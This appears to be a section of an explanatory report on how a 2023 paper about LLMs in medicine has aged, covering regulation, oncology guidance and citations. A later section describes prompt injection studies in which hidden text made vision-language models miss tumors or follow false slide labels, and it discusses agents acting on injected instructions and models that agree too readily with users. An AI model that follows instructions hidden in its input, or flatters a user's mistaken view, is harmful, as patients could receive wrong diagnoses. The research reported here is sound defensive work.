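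The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated. The senior doctors recognized the models' answers as machine-written at least 97% of the time, so they weren't effectively blinded, and the treating doctors' notes followed the clinic's own style. Still, favoritism is unlikely to explain all of a difference this large. Running a small model locally keeps the data on site, but in this case it would have given patients much worse advice. Larger open models do better but need more expensive hardware.

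### Open models

Clusmann and colleagues wanted non-commercial open-source models, so that a few global companies wouldn't control medical knowledge. Hospitals have mostly got free models from companies instead. Llama comes from Meta, which Clusmann and colleagues name as one of the firms dominating the field, and the other two models in the Mainz study come from Google and Mistral AI. These companies publish the trained parameters but not the full training data. Some non-commercial projects, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, publish both, but neither group of researchers used one.

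A downloaded model makes a hospital less dependent on the company that developed it. The hospital can keep using the model if the company raises prices or closes its service, and researchers can rerun an experiment on the same version. But the hospital still relies on the company to release a better model.

Open models also have drawbacks. They have generally been weaker than the best closed ones, as in the test on pancreatitis questions, where the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 hallucinated most often. Anyone can remove an open model's guardrails, and the developer can't recall a faulty version once people have copied it. These last two problems matter little for a hospital extracting data from its own records, but more for a health app from an unknown developer.

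Access to training data has improved less. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The chapter on these models has applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A summary may show the main sources, but researchers can't use it to check whether the data included a particular exam question or outdated guideline.

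### Research and teaching

Clusmann and colleagues recommended recording prompts and model versions partly because they saw small changes even between versions of GPT-3.5. Researchers can easily do this. Wiest and colleagues, for instance, published their final prompt and code. The request that developers keep old versions available is harder to meet, because a company can retire a model at any time. For now, a downloaded model is the more dependable way to repeat a study.

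*Nature* had already set rules for scientific writing in a January 2023 editorial, which Clusmann and colleagues cite. Authors had to disclose their use of an LLM and could not list one as an author. For universities, Clusmann and colleagues suggest software that detects machine-written text. The suggestion was weak even then, because OpenAI had withdrawn its own detector in July 2023 for low accuracy.

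Clusmann and colleagues also want every student to learn about the biases and limits of LLMs and how to phrase a prompt, but they cite no evidence that such a course reduces errors. The advice on prompts may become outdated quickly, because Wiest and colleagues found that wording mattered most for the smallest model. Wording still matters, though, as the drop in false ascites reports shows. A course on how these models fail would probably stay useful for longer.

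### Is a medical chatbot a medical device?

Clusmann and colleagues write that a legal framework "will need to be established" before doctors use LLMs for decisions or treatment advice. In one of the two sources they cite for this, *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (June 2023), Stephen Gilbert and four coauthors argue that much of the law already exists. Gilbert works on medical device regulation at the same Dresden center as Kather, EKFZ for Digital Health, which summarizes the argument in *Dangerous chatbots*.

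The law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis, treatment or another medical purpose. Gilbert and colleagues therefore argue that almost every medical use of an LLM needs regulatory control in the EU and the US. American law exempts some software that supports doctors, but they say LLMs don't qualify because their answers aren't explainable. They also find that current chatbots fall short on bias control, oversight, validation and transparency. So for most uses, developers can't yet show that they meet the requirements for the approval they need.

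Much depends on the word "intends". The British regulator, the MHRA, took a narrower view in March 2023. It wrote in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* that a general-purpose LLM is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that a model developed or adapted for medicine probably is one. Two chatbots could therefore give a patient the same answer about chest pain, and only the one marketed for medical use would need approval.

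A year later, Kather, Freyer, Wiest and colleagues called for new frameworks suited to LLMs in *A future role for health applications of large language models* (2024), and for regulators to enforce the existing rules in the meantime. According to TU Dresden's statement on the paper, *Safe use of large language models in medicine* (2024), an app that gives laypeople specific advice on diagnosis or treatment is a medical device under both EU and US law, and unapproved ones are clearly on the market. Freyer and colleagues warn that if regulators are afraid to act against large technology companies, harm to patients will force them to act later, and the backlash could also hurt useful products.

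An Android app with an estimated five million downloads by June 2024 offered an "AI Doctor" that ran on GPT-4. When a tester described chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight, the app suggested jet lag and advised rest and light exercise. Those symptoms can mean a blood clot in the lungs, which is an emergency.

This app was an easy case because it presented itself as a doctor, but general chatbots such as ChatGPT are harder. In *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues argue that an LLM with therapy-like functions should count as a medical device, so that a company can't avoid the rules by calling its product something else. This seems right for products that regularly act as therapists. But applying this rule to every chatbot that answers a health question might lead companies to block such questions, and patients would lose good advice along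 with bad.

#### The European Union

Since 2024 the EU has had two relevant laws, the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including data governance, human oversight, logging and cybersecurity. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that a medical device counts as high-risk if it needs an assessment by an outside body, as most AI devices do. Some low-risk devices that makers may certify themselves can be exempt from these duties.

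An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed these duties. Stand-alone high-risk systems, which the Act lists in Annex III, must now comply from 2 December 2027. Products under the existing safety laws listed in Annex I have until 2 August 2028. Freshfields, another law firm, confirms that medical devices belong to the second group, so the later date normally applies to them. However, IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, written before the final text, notes that Annex III may also include some medical devices, so the earlier date may apply to those. Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is a likely example, since Annex III names that use.

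The Medical Device Regulation still applies to medical LLMs during the delay. But the technical standards for complying with the AI Act are late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard for high-risk AI by October 2026.

#### The United States

The US is further behind on rules specific to LLMs. In August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), this was the agency's first attempt at a comprehensive plan for such devices. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the paper contains 26 questions and isn't even draft guidance. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no medical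 device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way.

The FDA's main idea is to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A tool that explains a leaflet would face lighter requirements than one that orders drugs. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* describes a possible approval process in which a device first takes benchmark tests, then must be shown to work in clinical use, and is monitored after release.

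The FDA also suggests that a company such as OpenAI could file information about its model for device makers to rely on. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing wouldn't authorize the model for medical use, and device makers would still have to show that their product is safe. That could be difficult for a small firm whose supplier controls the model. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want to place more responsibility on technology companies. The groups argue that these companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

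#### The case against stricter rules

Device makers object mainly to duplication. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry association MedTech Europe argues that the EU's device rules are already rigorous, so a second set of duties adds paperwork and may delay useful products without making them safer. It wanted the AI requirements inside the device rules. The Parliament supported this, but the Council, which represents the member states, opposed it and prevailed.

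MedTech Europe has a commercial interest, but others share some of its concerns. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed those demands. Team-NB, which represents the bodies that assess devices in Europe, warns that these bodies may need a new official designation under the AI Act before they can do the work, and that governments have let almost two years pass without preparing for it.

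Delay can also hurt patients. In the test by Wu and colleagues, doing nothing was riskier than following any of the models. That supports quick approval for tools that pass good tests, and it makes duplicate paperwork hard to defend. The tests are still needed to show which tools are better than nothing. The EU may still fix the overlap between the AI Act and its medical device rules. The Commission can now limit AI Act duties that repeat the device rules, and in December 2025 it proposed making the device rules the main framework.

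### Guidance for cancer doctors

While the legislators argued, the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) wrote guidance of its own, known as ELCAP, with Kather as last author. Twenty experts, among them oncologists, statisticians, ethicists and people who spoke for patients, worked on it from November 2024 to February 2025, and ESMO published it that October. NCT/UCC Dresden's *Safe use of large language models in oncology* (2025) summarizes its 23 consensus statements, which set different requirements for three kinds of use:

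- **Patients:** A chatbot that explains a disease or helps with symptoms should add to normal care. Clinicians should supervise it, and there must be strong data protection and a clear route to a human when something goes wrong.
- **Clinicians:** Tools for decisions, documentation or translation need formal validation and a plain account of their limits. A human remains accountable for every clinical decision.
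- **Institutions:** Systems that work in the background of health records, for example to extract data or match patients to trials, need testing before use and continuous monitoring for bias and changes in performance. The hospital must validate them again when its procedures or data sources change.

ELCAP is much more usable than the 2023 article, which calls for safety and validity in general but doesn't specify what a hospital should check for each use. Under ELCAP, the Llama 2 software from Kather's group would be an institutional system. A hospital that validated the software on English notes and then added German ones would have to validate it again. The three models in the Mainz study were doing a clinician's task, and a third or more of the ratings were hazardous, so they seem unlikely to pass formal validation.

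ELCAP also assigns accountability, which Clusmann and colleagues only said was missing. But it makes people, usually doctors, responsible for clinical decisions at a time when American doctors are asking for developers to take on more of that responsibility. It's hardly fair to blame doctors for a model fault they had no way to notice.

The guidance has no legal force, and expert consensus isn't evidence that following it makes patients safer. It also covers only assistive models that work under human oversight. Kather said agents, which can start actions without a prompt, will need separate guidance.

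## How has the paper been cited, and what did its authors write next?

A citation aggregator showed 458 citations of the 2023 article in early 2026, which is a lot for a perspective less than three years old. The best-known overview of the subject, *Large language models in medicine* by Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, has several times as many. It appeared in *Nature Medicine* almost three months before the article by Clusmann and colleagues. Peng, Tuo and colleagues (2026) rank it first in their study of the field, *Mapping the generative era*, with 2,129 citations in Web of Science, a database of scholarly literature. The real gap is probably even wider, because aggregators often count preprints and theses that Web of Science leaves out.

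Both articles came out just as research on LLMs in healthcare was starting to grow quickly. Peng and colleagues found 4 papers on the subject from 2022, 198 from 2023 and 1,327 from 2025. Nearly every new paper cites something in its opening sentences, and an early overview with a general title is a convenient choice.

The 2023 article is missing from Peng and colleagues' list of the ten most cited papers, although 458 citations would have put it third and the list ends at 242. This is probably because they searched only 12 Web of Science subject categories, such as surgery, oncology, and general and internal medicine, and left out research and experimental medicine, where *Communications Medicine* would most naturally belong. This isn't certain, because a journal can be in more than one category.

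The top ten also, surprisingly, includes no paper with Kung or Sallam as first author, although they are the study's two most co-cited authors. At least one of the study's other figures must also be wrong. Peng and colleagues report that the keyword "artificial intelligence" occurs 757 times in general and internal medicine, but they counted each keyword once per paper and had only 475 papers in that field. So the article's absence from the top ten is poor evidence that it had little influence.

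### What other authors use it for

Bobolea, Hinoveanu and colleagues (2025) cite the article four times in one paragraph of *Exploring Artificial Intelligence's Potential to Enhance Conventional Anticancer Drug Development*, each time together with other works. They use it to define LLMs and to explain that these models learn from large, varied collections of text. Both uses are reasonable, though many other papers would have worked just as well.

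Bobolea and colleagues cite the article more carelessly in the rest of the paragraph. They cite it for the claim that ChatGPT had over 1 billion monthly users by March 2023, but its main text gives no such figure. The figure is probably wrong, since OpenAI reported only 100 million weekly users that November. They also cite the article for a list of models that includes Gemini and Llama 3. Google released Gemini in December 2023 and Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, so an article from October 2023 can't be the source for either. Another work in the same citation may be the source for both the user figure and the list.

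Hilgers also credits the article in *Introduction to Large Language Models*, his slides for a 2026 training school, on a slide about the variety of possible clinical uses. His next slide lists hallucination, privacy, bias and outdated knowledge as limitations. All four are in the article, but he gives no source for them. Hilgers has also written with Clusmann and Kather, so his slides don't show that the article reached people beyond their collaborators.

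The authors themselves cite it in much the same way. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models in Oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2024) cites it alongside Thirunavukarasu and colleagues to support a sentence about the many proposed uses of LLMs. *Transforming healthcare with large language models* (Umar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) lists both overviews among its references. These seem to be numbered in order of first use, and the 2023 article is number 10 of 97, so the citation is probably in the introduction.

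A handful of citing papers can show that the article is used in a certain way, but not how often. Bobolea, Hilgers and the authors themselves don't discuss any of its arguments or rely on it for a claim about a particular risk, but some of the hundreds of other citing papers may well do so. To find out, someone would have to classify the citations in a random sample of those papers. For now, the citation count mostly shows that researchers found the article a handy reference, and is much weaker evidence that it changed what anyone thought or did.

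### Can a hidden instruction make a model miss a tumor?

The authors have since worked on several of the problems they raised in 2023. Kather co-authored papers on regulation, as well as the guidance for cancer doctors and the systematic review by Busch and colleagues. The clearest change is in the team's approach to prompt injection, which the 2023 article mentions only as a way to steal data. In 2024, Clusmann, Kather and six colleagues tested whether it could change a model's medical judgment.

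They wanted to know whether an attacker could make a model overlook a tumor. The attacker would need access only to the material a user gives the model, not to the model itself. The team took images from nine patients with clearly visible liver tumors, divided equally between CT, MRI and ultrasound. They tested four models that can interpret images and text: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. A physician judged whether the model had missed the tumor in each answer.

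Every model missed more tumors when its input was manipulated. The models missed between 19% and 52% of tumors without manipulation, and between 57% and 89% in the 297 tests with it. The direction of this result is convincing because it was the same for all four models, but the percentages are rough because the team used the same nine patients repeatedly.

The models also missed many obvious tumors even when nobody interfered, so they weren't fit to read scans. The attack is more worrying for future models that are accurate enough for doctors to trust. Clusmann and colleagues think the problem will be hard to fix, because a model takes in its instructions and its data through the same input.

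The team had also planned to test Gemini 1.5, but its guardrails stopped it from interpreting radiology images. This protected it from the attack but also made it useless for the task, which illustrates the 2023 article's point that guardrails can be a limitation.

*Nature Communications* published the study in February 2025 as *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025). In the 2024 preprint, the authors still encourage hospitals to adopt these models, but want people to double-check critical decisions. That should work if a radiologist looks at the scan, since the tumors were easy to see, but not if the radiologist reads only the model's report. A full second reading would also use up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

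#### Misleading text without an attacker

Text can also mislead a model by accident. Pathologists sometimes write on tissue slides, for example for teaching or to mark cancer tissue for genetic tests. For a study in *NEJM AI*, Clusmann, Kather, the pathologist Sebastian Foersch and others tested Claude and GPT-4o on microscope images with added text, some of it correct and some false. According to a German-language press release from Universitätsmedizin Mainz, *Forschende aus Mainz und Dresden beschreiben mögliche Schwachstelle populärer KI-Modelle* (2025), the models were almost perfect when the text was correct, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero when it was false.

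The almost perfect score should worry people too. Foersch says the models mostly repeated the added text, as if they had lost everything they had learned about tissue. A model could do very well on a test because someone had left the diagnosis on the image. Hospitals and researchers who evaluate such models should check their test images for written diagnoses and include some images with wrong labels.

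Universitätsmedizin Mainz expects models with special training in pathology to be less easily misled. This is plausible, but the study tested only general commercial models, and Foersch's team is developing a specialized one. In the 2024 preprint, Kather declares consulting for eight companies, up from three in 2023, and shares in another, StratifAI. A finding that general chatbots are unreliable at pathology could help companies that sell specialized software, but this is no reason to doubt the results, which other researchers can check fairly cheaply.

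Zhang, Qadir and colleagues studied prompt injection in surgery in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (2026). The ten authors include Clusmann, Kather and Fiona Kolbinger from the 2023 team, who were still working on prompt injection in July 2026.

#### Agents

The 2023 article is mostly about models that answer a person's questions. Truhn and Kather (2026) write in *Large language models in healthcare* that LLMs are changing from tools for finding information into agentic systems that support complex decisions. Kather's group has built an agent for oncology decisions, which Hilgers uses as an example in his slides.

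Agents make prompt injection more dangerous because they can act through other software. If a chatbot follows a hidden instruction, it produces a false statement that a doctor may still catch. An agent might order the wrong test or send a patient's data to someone before anyone reads its output. Little medical research covered agents until recently. Peng and colleagues found only 16 papers that used agent-related terms, 14 of them from 2025.

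### The 2026 review in *Nature*

In 2026, *Nature* published the review *Safety and security of large language models in healthcare*, the authors' fullest later treatment of the subject. Clusmann is the first of its fifteen authors and Kather the last. Of their 2023 coauthors, only Kolbinger and Narmin Ghaffari Laleh returned. The new coauthors include Stephen Gilbert, a specialist in device regulation, and the participating institutions include The Light Collective, a patient rights network. *Wie sich Risiken großer Sprachmodelle im Gesundheitssektor verringern lassen*, an August 2026 news report in Deutsches Ärzteblatt, lists cybersecurity, regulation, ethics and behavioral psychology among the fields the review covers.

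The Dresden center's own summary, EKFZ for Digital Health's *Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), divides the risks into three groups:

- Security risks come from people who tamper with training data, interfere with a model's behavior or hide instructions in its input. Weak IT systems can also expose patient data or stop working.
- Some safety risks come from the model itself. It may hallucinate, or adapt its answer too much to what the user seems to expect and so reinforce a mistake.
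- The way clinicians use a model creates further risks. They may rely too much on a confident answer (automation bias) or accept one because it supports what they already think (confirmation bias). Answers also become less reliable in long or complex conversations.

The authors add that many of the LLM systems hospitals use don't run on the hospital's own computers, which raises questions about who controls the data. Some staff also use LLMs without official approval or safeguards, which the authors call shadow use.

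This grouping is useful because each kind of risk needs a different remedy. Improving a model's accuracy may reduce hallucinations without stopping it from following hidden instructions, and a tired doctor may still believe a secure model's false output. But the groups overlap in practice. For example, if an attacker makes a model overlook a tumor, the patient is harmed only if the doctor also accepts the report.

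The 2023 article credits reinforcement learning from human feedback with making ChatGPT's output more credible. But people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them, so the same training probably also makes models too agreeable. A doctor who asks whether a patient's chest pain is just heartburn needs a model that will disagree if the symptoms suggest something else.

Compared with 2023, the main subjects have changed as follows:

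| Subject | 2023 article | 2026 review | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A potentially fatal error, with printed examples | A risk that comes from the model itself | Kept |
| Prompt injection | A way to steal data | Also a way to cause a wrong diagnosis | Sharpened |
| Privacy | Leaks, with secure applications as a possible solution | Control over data outside the hospital, and shadow use | Sharpened |
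| Overreliance | Mainly a worry about students | A risk in clinicians' decisions | Extended |
| Accountability | A gap that the law must fill | Clear responsibilities within each institution | Sharpened |
| Tampering with training data | Not a main concern | A security risk | Added |
| Monitoring after introduction | Little detail | Local teams and shared centers | Added |

It's harder to tell what the authors dropped, because EKFZ for Digital Health's summary is short and the review may cover topics it leaves out. The summary doesn't mention bias between groups of patients, guardrails that hide real differences between men and women, or non-commercial open-source models. If bias has become a minor topic, that would be a step backward, because evidence of bias has grown since 2023. The summary also omits student cheating and fabricated papers, but these don't really belong in a review about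 patient safety.

#### What the review proposes

Some proposals are familiar from 2023, such as selecting training data carefully and building in safeguards during development. The authors also want models to be evaluated systematically before hospitals use them and monitored continuously afterward. They say that regulators have approved only a small share of AI systems as medical devices, and that the current rules were not written for software that keeps changing.

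The newer ideas are more practical. Each hospital would have a local team to oversee its AI systems. This could help with unapproved use of AI, because staff could ask the team which tools they may use and for what. A ban alone probably wouldn't achieve much, since anyone can open a chatbot on a phone. But the team would need doctors, IT staff and people who understand the law, and a small hospital may struggle to find them.

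The authors also propose security operations centers for AI, which would detect incidents across many institutions and coordinate the response. Ordinary security operations centers monitor computer networks for break-ins. Sharing a center makes sense because if an update makes a widely used model miss a certain kind of tumor, each hospital might see one odd case and dismiss it, while a center with reports from fifty hospitals could notice the pattern.

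Such a center would need a way to learn about bad answers, though. Unlike a break-in, which often leaves traces in a network's records, a report that fails to mention a tumor looks like any other report. Hospitals would have to compare a sample of the model's answers with later diagnoses and pass on the errors, without adding to the privacy problem by sending patients' records to another organization.

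The authors still consider human oversight essential, but they warn that clinicians may trust a confident model too much, which makes them less effective as a safeguard. Doctors could partly address this by recording their own opinion before they see the model's output. This would take time, so hospitals would probably have to reserve it for decisions where a mistake could do serious harm.
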